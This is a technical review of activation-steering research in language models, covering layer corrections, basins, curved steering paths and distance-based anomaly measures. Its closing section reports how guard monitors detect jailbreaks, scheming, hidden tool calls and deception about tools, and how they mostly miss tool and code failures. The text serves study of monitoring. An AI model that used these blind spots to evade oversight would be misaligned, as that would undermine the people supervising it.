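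It is less clear that the layers subtract from a Gaussian vector because it is unnatural. Patrawala and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, layers of Llama 3.1 8B slightly oppose changes in most directions. The layers would oppose a natural activation in the same way, but they also add new content in response to combinations of features it contains. A Gaussian vector may shrink simply because it prompts fewer of these additions.

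### Boundaries between pairs, and drift over layers

Speed distinguishes natural from synthetic vectors when the circle passes through two activations and the measurement spans several layers, but not when it is measured at a single activation and across a single layer. For each activation, Finlayson and colleagues found the nearest low point in speed, then measured how much the speed rose between the two low points. This rise is zero if both activations share one basin. Ranking pairs by the rise separated natural pairs from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984, depending on the model, and from shuffled ones with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.996.

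The boundaries may again result from the model simply being good at prediction. Tokens from different documents usually call for different continuations, so the later layers have to map them to different outputs. Gaussian vectors don't represent particular words, and nothing in training required the layers to separate them. If so, the boundaries show that the layers distinguish real inputs, but not that they correct errors.

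As further evidence of correction, Finlayson and colleagues report that synthetic vectors behave more like natural activations as they pass through the network. In Llama, their norm growth approaches the natural rate over successive layers. Norm-matched vectors enter the dip almost immediately, and shuffled ones eventually reach the bump.

Dilution alone could produce the same trend. Suppose an inserted vector has an unnatural part of length 1, and the layers add ordinary content until the rest of the stream has length 4. If the two are perpendicular, the unnatural part makes up only about 6% of the total squared length, even though no layer has removed any of it.

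Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the displacement more directly. They added a concept vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the result with an undisturbed run at every later layer. The cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1, which dilution could explain. But the component of the difference along the injected vector also decayed roughly exponentially. Dilution can't shrink that component, so some layers must subtract the injected vector. The displacement may still have moved partly into other directions. Hahami and colleagues don't report the total length of the difference between the runs, which would be needed to rule this out.

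Any correction also has a limited range. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's opposition to the one before it begins to weaken once the previous layer's contribution is more than doubled. They suggest this is why steering sometimes needs vectors up to ten times a feature's highest natural value.

### Steering into a basin

If each kind of behaviour has its own basin, steering should work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues first looked at refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, many response tokens had two basins, one for compliant answers and one for refusals. When the model was about to explain why the sky is blue, moving only the first token of its response into the refusal basin made it refuse, and the following tokens mostly landed in that basin without further steering. Steering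 usually alters every token, whereas altering one was enough here, though this is a single illustrative case.

A quantitative test of the idea used languages. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations of English and Chinese Wikipedia pages at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it to the activation of an English token often makes the model predict a Chinese character next. A fixed steering strength can overshoot the Chinese basin for some tokens and fall short of it for others. An adaptive method therefore traces the speed along the circle in the steering direction for each token and picks the strength that lands at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin.

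They compared it with the unscaled vector, with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia tokens, and with an "oracle" that tries many strengths on each test token and keeps the best. The test used 10,000 tokens each from English Wikipedia and from other web pages. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the remainder of each total:

| Strength | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Web: non-Chinese | Web: Chinese |
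|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled vector | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive, into basin | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

Landing in the basin closed about 40% of the gap between the tuned fixed strength and the oracle on web pages, but only 9% on Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned. So the basin's position carries information about how hard to push, and it transfers to new text better than a tuned constant does. But the best strength for a token is often not the one at the bottom of the basin.

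The gain might also come from adapting the steering strength to each token, rather than from using the basins. Finlayson and colleagues compared their method only with fixed strengths. They did not test an adaptive rule that doesn't use basins, such as moving every activation until its coordinate along the steering vector equals the Chinese average.

English had the largest basin of the three languages mapped, including Greek, which suggests that it should be the easiest language to steer toward. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found that steering into English worked better than steering out of it in all eight comparisons with Chinese or Spanish. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 83% of outputs steered from Chinese to English reached the target language without heavy repetition, against 7% in the other direction. The difference was usually smaller, such as 35% against 21% in Gemma-4-12B. Between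 Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. A larger basin for English would explain this pattern, but so would a general tendency for models to fall back on English.

Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory. In many runs, they removed the context and left only a start-of-text marker before the activation. This isolates the feed-forward layers, but it makes even the "natural" activations unusual, since an activation from the middle of a page never comes straight after the marker in a real document. The norm-growth profiles looked similar when they restored the context. Patrawala and colleagues give another reason to expect that removing context has a modest effect. They found that each extra 1,000 tokens of context added only about one opposing pair of adjacent layers to the roughly eight to twelve that common tokens already had.

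The basins also don't show whether activations form a manifold, because most of the pairs came from unrelated documents. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, to behave in a more complicated way, and suggest that these may occupy a low-dimensional manifold.

### Are single concepts special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the threshold explanation of plateaus by comparing pushes along single concept directions with pushes along mixtures of two. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they took the largest movement each direction could cause and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two.

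Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for two perpendicular directions. A mixture at angle $\varphi$ has a share $\cos\varphi$ of one direction and $\sin\varphi$ of the other, and breaks the plateau at its own angle $\alpha$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted these angles with a *superellipse*:

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1.$$

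With $p=2$, the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as pure directions after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. As $p$ grows, the curve approaches a rectangle. The output then changes only when the push along one direction reaches that direction's threshold, so splitting a push between two directions wastes much of it.

For a small enough push $v$, $p$ must be 2 whatever the directions. The output moves by $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, so the squared length of this movement is quadratic in $v$. A quadratic function has at most $d$ independent sensitive directions, too few to single out tens of thousands of features. A larger $p$ requires pushes big enough that the layers no longer respond linearly.

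Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 concept directions from matched prompts. These cover traits such as gender and wealth, natural languages, and programming languages. They also tested SAE features, and directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect (a method called MELBO). Their controls were principal components, random directions, and averaged differences between unrelated activations. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

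| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| SAE features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Unrelated differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

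The last column follows from the superellipse. Suppose both directions are equally sensitive and the mixture is even, so that $\cos\varphi=\sin\varphi=1/\sqrt2$. If $R=\sin\alpha/\sin\alpha_1$ is the size of the push relative to that for a pure direction, then

$$2\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt2}\right)^p=1,\qquad R=2^{\frac12-\frac1p}.$$

At $p=2.3$, an even mixture of two concepts needs a push about 5% larger than a single concept does. If a push along one concept leaves the plateau at 30°, a push along the mixture leaves it at about 31.5°. If the two concepts had fully independent thresholds, the mixture would need a push 41% larger. The effect is small but consistent. The mean $p$ for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes of layer, text and threshold, and it fell smoothly to 2 as the directions were rotated towards random ones.

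The true effect may be larger, because the concept directions are only estimates of the directions the network uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a toy network that removes noise from sparse inputs and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. Along its true feature directions, $p$ was 3 to 3.4, so an even mixture needed a 12 to 15% larger push. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, $p$ fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models. But the toy network's neurons use a cubed tanh function, which is nearly flat around zero and so suppresses small inputs by design. The test therefore shows that the method can detect thresholds, but it doesn't show that language models have them.

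It also shows that the formula can't be extended from two directions to many. In a toy network with 8,192 features and a fitted $p$ of 2.91, the formula implies that a random push, spread over all the features, must be more than three times as large as a push along one feature. In practice, it only had to be 1.4 times as large.

Basins could explain a $p$ above 2 without any thresholds for single concepts. A push along the French direction leads towards the activations of real French text, while a push halfway between "French" and "poverty" may lead where there are few natural activations. The push towards real activations would reach a boundary sooner, as Giglemiani and colleagues found in GPT-2. The controls don't exclude this, because an average of unrelated differences doesn't lead towards any coherent kind of text. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing mixtures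 of concepts that often occur together with mixtures of concepts that never do. The penalty should be similar for both if thresholds are the explanation, and smaller for the common mixtures if basins are.

### Coherent text and correct answers

Even if later layers return displaced activations to a natural region, that region may be the wrong one. For the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes continues with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, and sometimes with Yangon. Both continuations are fluent and come from natural activations, so correction towards natural activations need not favour the correct answer.

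Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested how easily a model can be switched between right and wrong answers. The model answered each of 61 prompts 20 times and gave both right and wrong answers to 27 of them. Akarlar then replaced one activation in a run with the corresponding activation from a run with the opposite outcome. At the best layer, this turned a right answer into a wrong one in 87.5% of trials, but a wrong answer into a right one in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers occupy a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

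The asymmetry may be exaggerated. Sampling again gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so most answers to these prompts were wrong or unclassifiable anyway. All the control replacements were made in wrong runs, so it is unknown how often a correct run would have failed after a harmless replacement. Each rate also comes from only 24 trials at the best of 28 layers. Still, 33.3% is clearly above 10.4%, and a wrong answer evidently doesn't require an unnatural activation.

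Stability can itself cause errors. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) shows formally that where small changes in the activation barely affect the output, any information in the prompt that changes the activation only slightly also has little effect on the output. The model can then produce fluent text that doesn't reflect its context.

A model can also give incoherent answers when its internal measurements look normal. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studies the effect of adding noise to the hidden states of models that run the same layers repeatedly. At two of the noise levels, one model, LoopUS, kept its usual norm and its loop still contracted, but 71 to 89% of its answers were broken. A detector based on norm growth could miss failures like these.

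In Hahami and colleagues' experiments, injected vectors also affected the answers despite the recovery in the residual stream. A strong injection at the first layer raised Llama's logit for "yes" relative to "no" by about 3.2, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by roughly 25. This happened even for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Later layers can read a displaced activation before it recovers, and attention can carry its effects to other tokens.

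A model can also correct itself in the text it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes 146 cases in which steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic and the model then wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Unlike a pull towards natural activations, this kind of correction can use the question, which is still in the context.

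Coherence and correctness therefore need separate tests. Srivastav tested both by steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese on 200 science questions. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions, but accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from responses with no valid final answer, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Strong steering produced Chinese on every question but no valid answers. A test that only checked for Chinese characters, like the one Finlayson and colleagues used, would have rated the strong setting highest.

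Steering can preserve both the probability and the accuracy of a model's answers. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steered answers were almost as probable under the unsteered model as ordinary ones, and accuracy rose by 4.86 points on average. Other losses are harder to detect with probabilities or multiple-choice scores. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) finds that steered text is more ambiguous and contradictory, and offers less evidence for its claims.

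## What happens when steering leaves the manifold

Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, like the loop they form in a language model's activations. Monday and Thursday are then about 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. This point is between 0.81 and 1.22 from every weekday, whereas the midpoint of the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

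If later layers read the weekday from a point's direction from the centre, the straight path from Monday to Thursday still passes Tuesday and Wednesday, but quickly. They are the nearest days for 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the arc. The signal is also weakest there, because that part of the path is closest to the centre. The output would therefore probably jump from Monday to Thursday, perhaps with something unrelated in between.

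### Straight and curved paths in Llama

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through these averages, using the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.

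They steered from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and inserted each point into 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more combined probability than any single day.

To score the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions for each answer. They measured the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ as

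$$d(p,q)=-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

The sum is the overlap between the distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. A path's score is the total distance from its 50 outputs to the nearest points on the output curve, so a low score means that the outputs resemble the model's natural answers. Dividing a score $s$ by 50 gives the average distance per output, which corresponds to a typical overlap of $e^{-s/50}$:

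| Task | Straight: score | Curved: score | Straight: typical overlap | Curved: typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Steering along the curved path improved the score by a factor of 2.8 on average. For weekdays and months, steering along the straight path also produced outputs close to natural ones most of the time, so departures from natural outputs must be brief or mild. The departures are much larger for ages.

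Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search didn't use the activation curve, but it found paths that bent towards that curve. The fit to the curve ($R^2$) was 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for the straight line, and 0.47 for ages, against 0.24.

So activations that produce a natural sequence of outputs tend to lie near the curve. But for every task except weekdays, the search penalized unusual vector lengths to avoid what the paper calls a "high-norm shortcut", so some activations far from the curve evidently produce natural outputs too.

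### Grids and a simulated car

The curved shape can also come from the prompt, rather than from facts the model learned in training. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 25 unrelated nouns on a 5 by 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it. From this prompt, the model learns to predict neighbouring words, and its activations form a curved sheet that matches the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions along one dimension of the grid and left their position on the other almost unchanged. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump from the start to the end. The results were similar for a 9 by 9 grid rolled into a cylinder.

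They also trained a small image network on Mountain Car, a game in which a car must climb out of a valley. The network encodes each frame as 64 numbers and predicts the next frame. The encodings for successive car positions form a curve that folds back on itself. When they steered along this curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then appeared at its destination.

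*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an account of the same experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that some straight lines between two positions cross the part of the curve that represents a third. The car then appears at that third position. The activation at the crossing is natural but the position is wrong, so a check for unnatural activations would miss the error.

The numerical scores for Mountain Car are weaker evidence than the frames because of how Wurgaft and colleagues computed them. They derived the "output distribution" over positions from each encoding's distances to points on the activation curve, so the match between activations and outputs is partly a result of the method.

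### Shifting a mean without changing the spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task with a measurable side effect. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 integers, the model's predictions for the next one closely followed that distribution.

They then took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them towards the average activation for a mean of 700. Halfway, the predictions should have a mean of 500 and the same spread as before. Steering in a straight line made them much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500, whereas steering along a curve through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread much closer to the original.

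The task itself doesn't require a curve. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a normal distribution is

$$-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2},$$

which is linear in the mean $\mu$. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly the normal distribution with mean 500 and the same $\sigma$. If the model's predictions were exactly normal and its log-probabilities depended linearly on the activation, straight steering would have worked. The failure must come from some departure from this ideal, such as heavier tails or the final normalisation.

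Natural activations can also produce wide predictions. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread of its predictions grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. Lists with a larger standard deviation also produce wide predictions. The straight path may have left the curve for a standard deviation of 100 and landed near natural activations for a wider distribution. In that case, steering had an unwanted side effect but stayed within the region of natural activations.

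### What else differs between the paths

In the language-model experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, the two methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced as well as in the shape of the path. Straight steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, while curved steering changed only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. An average over many prompts lacks what is specific to each one, so replacing the whole activation could make the output less natural even if the paths were identical. The factor of 2.8 combines the effects of path shape and replacement. One could estimate the effect of replacement alone by comparing scores at the ends of the paths, where both methods target the same average.

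*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by restricting both paths to the same 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The curve's advantage almost disappeared. For weekdays, the straight path scored 0.1014 and the curve 0.1011. The curve was slightly better for letters, and the straight path for months and ages.

However, neither path steered well. On the weekday task, a weekday was the most likely next token at fewer than 5% of the points along either path. Because both paths barely controlled the output, comparing them can't establish which shape is better. It is unclear why the same kind of edit worked so much better for Wurgaft and colleagues.

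Oozeer and colleagues got a far better weekday score, 0.0085, by replacing the whole activation along a path chosen to keep changes in the output small. They didn't test whole-activation replacement along a straight path, so the gain could come from the path or from the replacement. A calculation of the best path that used much more compute gave points that differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The two paths would also agree this closely if neither had moved far from the straight line.

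The Mountain Car experiment better isolates the effect of the path's shape, because both methods replace all 64 numbers in the encoding. Sarfati and colleagues also compare two paths in the same layer with the same endpoints, but their straight path may not have left the natural region. The clearest evidence that distance from natural activations itself causes bad outputs therefore comes from a small image network.

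Even there, the curve may help only because it passes through the averages for intermediate positions. On the weekday circle, a chain of short straight lines between neighbouring days stays within 0.10 of the arc. When Bhalla and colleagues steered along such a chain of averages in their earlier experiment, the outputs changed smoothly. These results support staying near natural activations, but they don't show that natural activations form a smooth manifold.

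The scoring also favours curved paths because it rewards natural answers for the days in between. Someone who wants to change an answer from Monday to Thursday doesn't need those intermediate answers, and both paths end at the Thursday average. An edit with no effect would also score well, since the model would still give a natural answer.

### Steering strength and fluency

Ordinary steering, which adds one fixed vector to every activation, can move activations off the manifold even at the intended strength. On the weekday circle, the vector from Monday to Thursday moves Monday exactly to Thursday, but it moves Saturday to a point 2.19 from the centre, far outside the circle and closest in direction to Friday. This is one reason to set the strength separately for each token, as the basin-based method does.

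Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured how the effects of steering change with strength in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each prompt they wrote two answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

$$\text{preference}=\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\ln\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}.$$

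Suppose steering raises the first answer's probability from 2% to 3% and lowers the second's from 6% to 1%. Preference rises from −1.1 to 1.1, but utility falls from −2.4 to −3.2 because the answers' combined probability drops from 8% to 4%. Utility is meant to measure coherence, but it also falls if the model switches to a different good answer.

Preference rose about linearly at low steering strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Fine-tuning a few of the model's weights and then scaling the change up or down gave similar curves.

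Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to leaving the manifold. They assume that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold, and model this reliability at positive strengths $m$ as

$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+},$$

where $m_+$ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, and $L_+$ and $p_+$ set how quickly reliability falls on either side. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The resulting curves fit the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases.

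Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that beyond some strength, more steering increases preference only a little and reduces coherence further. It doesn't show that distance from the manifold causes the decline in utility, because they never measure that distance. Each fitted curve has eight or nine adjustable parameters and could match many smooth rises and declines. Utility would also decline if the vector pushed the activation towards natural states that suit a different prompt.

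### Vectors that point the wrong way

Steering can also fail because the vector doesn't represent the intended behaviour. In the same study, steering Gemma with the difference between average activations raised accuracy on a test of psychopathic traits from 50% to only 53%, while a vector trained to increase preference and preserve utility reached 99%. On ten other concepts, the trained vector scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for the difference of averages. Both methods steer in a straight line by adding one fixed vector, so the improvement came from using a better vector and didn't require a curved path.

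Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. They built difference-of-averages vectors for 38 sets of multiple-choice questions in six models, and defined steerability as how fast the preferred answer's score rises with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

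$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_++\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_-},$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76. The intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations, which they estimated with TwoNN, predicted much less, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39 depending on the model.

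Sampling error gives one reason why noise would matter. If one estimates the vector from $n$ independent examples in each group, and $S$ is the ratio for the true difference, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/(nS)}}.$$

With 100 examples per group, this is 0.95 when $S$ is 0.1, but only 0.71 when $S$ is 0.01. In the second case, moving an activation by 1 along the true direction also moves it by 1 in irrelevant directions. Raising the strength to compensate for a poor vector therefore pushes the activation further from where it started, so steering with a wrong vector can also make the activation leave the manifold.

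Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this explanation on synthetic activations with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how well the estimated vector matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91) and only weakly with how many other features were active (−0.33). In real models, the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences predicted steerability almost as well as the ratio did. The cosine ignores vector length, so the link between the ratio and steerability is probably not due to length alone, though longer vectors may raise both. The evidence is correlational, and the study didn't test fluency, so a vector with a high ratio could still damage the model's writing.

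### Where straight lines work

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* says that straight-line steering succeeds when a concept lies on a straight line in the model's activations. Steering this way can also work on a curve if the step is short, because halving a small step along the tangent cuts the endpoint's distance from the curve to about a quarter. This may partly explain why preference rises linearly at low steering strengths, before utility has fallen much.

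Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the curvature directly in *Curveball Steering*. They placed two groups of synthetic points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions and steered from one group to the other. Their curved method had a clear advantage only on strongly curved spheres, where it left points about a third as far from the surface as straight steering did. No network processed these points, so the experiment doesn't test whether leaving the surface does any harm.

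It is unclear how curved the activations for behaviours such as power-seeking are. Raval and colleagues compared curved with straight distances in a compressed version of the activations, and treated ratios other than 1 as evidence against flatness. But the two distances have different scales. If decompression triples every distance in a flat set, the ratio is 3 even though nothing is curved. Their curved steering method did outperform a straight one on several behaviours in two small models, which is more direct evidence that curves can help.

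Many behaviours have no obvious curve for steering to follow. Wurgaft and colleagues needed labelled examples of each weekday or age and a known arrangement of the values. They leave refusal and sycophancy to future work. Making a model refuse only requires reaching activations that lead to refusal, and there may be no useful states on the way there.

Some methods need less information. Raval and colleagues use only two labelled groups, and Oozeer and colleagues learn a path from the model's outputs without labelling individual prompts. Compared with a straight line, the learned path gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. It gave the target answer a higher probability on all four tasks. One can also steer in a straight line and then use a diffusion model to move the result back towards natural activations.

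## Measuring distance from natural activations and moving back

Moving a steered activation back towards natural ones requires a measure of its distance from them. Nobody has an equation for the activation manifold, so practical measures compare the activation with a sample of natural activations. These measures differ in what they assume about the sample's shape.

### Flat subspaces and Gaussians

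The simplest measure assumes that natural activations lie near a flat subspace. It takes their mean $\mu$ and their $k$ leading principal components, the columns of $U$, and computes the length of whatever these leave out:

$$r(x)=\lVert(I-UU^\top)(x-\mu)\rVert.$$

The earlier cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 748. With $k=20$, a natural activation has a residual of about 0.27, and a push of length 1 in a random direction raises it to about 1.02. But a push of length 10 along one of the 20 leading directions, which is ten standard deviations, doesn't change the residual.

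*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the last token's activation changes from one layer to the next. When an input triggers misbehaviour, the most informative shifts occur in coordinates that vary little on clean inputs, so the method divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's usual standard deviation.

*Mahalanobis distance* extends this scaling to correlated coordinates. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural activations, the distance is

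$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 20. Lee and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance in 2018 to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. According to *ReMaD* (2026), their version gives each class its own mean, uses one covariance matrix for all classes, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean.

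Mahalanobis distance ranks points as the density of a fitted Gaussian does, so it fails where a Gaussian is the wrong shape. For points spread evenly around the unit circle, the covariance $\Sigma$ is half the identity matrix, so every natural point is at distance $\sqrt2$. The empty centre is at distance 0, which wrongly makes it more typical than any natural point.

The same problem arises in high dimensions even without curvature. Natural activations have an average $D^2$ of $d$, so in 4,096 dimensions a typical one is about 64 from the mean, and the mean resembles none of them. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes a score that measures the gap between $\sqrt d$ and a vector's length, in a space where familiar data should follow a standard Gaussian. This score would detect the centre of the circle but not the Gaussian vectors from the earlier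 experiments, because they share the mean and covariance of natural activations and so have the same average $D^2$. Norm growth separates those Gaussian vectors from natural activations well.

### Stored neighbours and learned densities

Another approach stores the sampled activations and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) rescales every stored activation to unit length, measures the distance from each to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and sets a threshold that a chosen share of these distances, say 5%, exceed. A new activation counts as unfamiliar if the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour is above the threshold.

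The centre of a ring is one radius away from every stored point, so this measure can flag it. But if the ring is centred on the origin, the rescaling moves a point near the centre, such as (0.1, 0), to (1, 0), which is on the ring, so the measure no longer flags it. In high dimensions, even natural activations have no close neighbours, so a small displacement barely changes the score. *ReMaD* also points out that the search takes a lot of computation for large samples.

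A generative model can instead learn the density of natural activations without assuming a fixed shape or storing a sample. However, a point with high density can still be atypical. In $d$ dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian is $e^{d/2}$ times higher at its mean than at the distance where most of its samples lie. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the "likelihood paradox" that Nalisnick and colleagues identified, in which generative models often assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to the kind of data they trained on.

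### Flagging unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Measures with weaker assumptions haven't worked much better on language models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained names from one group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained names from another. They fitted detectors to activations from easy questions with names from the first group, then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names from both groups.

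Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, reached 0.85 and 0.76. The density from a normalising flow, a generative model that computes exact densities, reached only 0.58 on Llama. Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor tended to do well or badly on the same datasets and layers, with a correlation of 0.97.

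Results depended more on the task than on the measure. On Llama, the average score across all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for sentiment.

The detectors also did not pick out wrong answers specifically. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.75) than on those where it gave a wrong one (0.71). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore recommends reading such distances as signs of familiarity, not of confidence in a response.

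Familiarity can still help a monitor. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard's final-layer activations on safe conversations and added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score. With thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught these shares of the excluded failures:

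| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The average over these seven sets rose from 31% to 38%. (The published averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include a set of familiar failures.) Adding perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, raised the seven-set average to 39%.

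The failures with tools and code remained almost undetectable. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and many of the unfamiliar ones fell near it. The researchers suggest that the network discards distinctions that didn't matter in its training. If two inputs have nearly the same activation, no measure of distance between activations can separate them.

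Harmless but unfamiliar inputs also cause false alarms. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations after machine translation into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. Twenty examples can be enough because they add variance in the direction that separates Swahili from English, and the squared Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance. If 20 of 40,000 reference points lie far out in some direction, similar points will have a squared distance of at most about 2,000 along that direction, no matter how far out the points lie.

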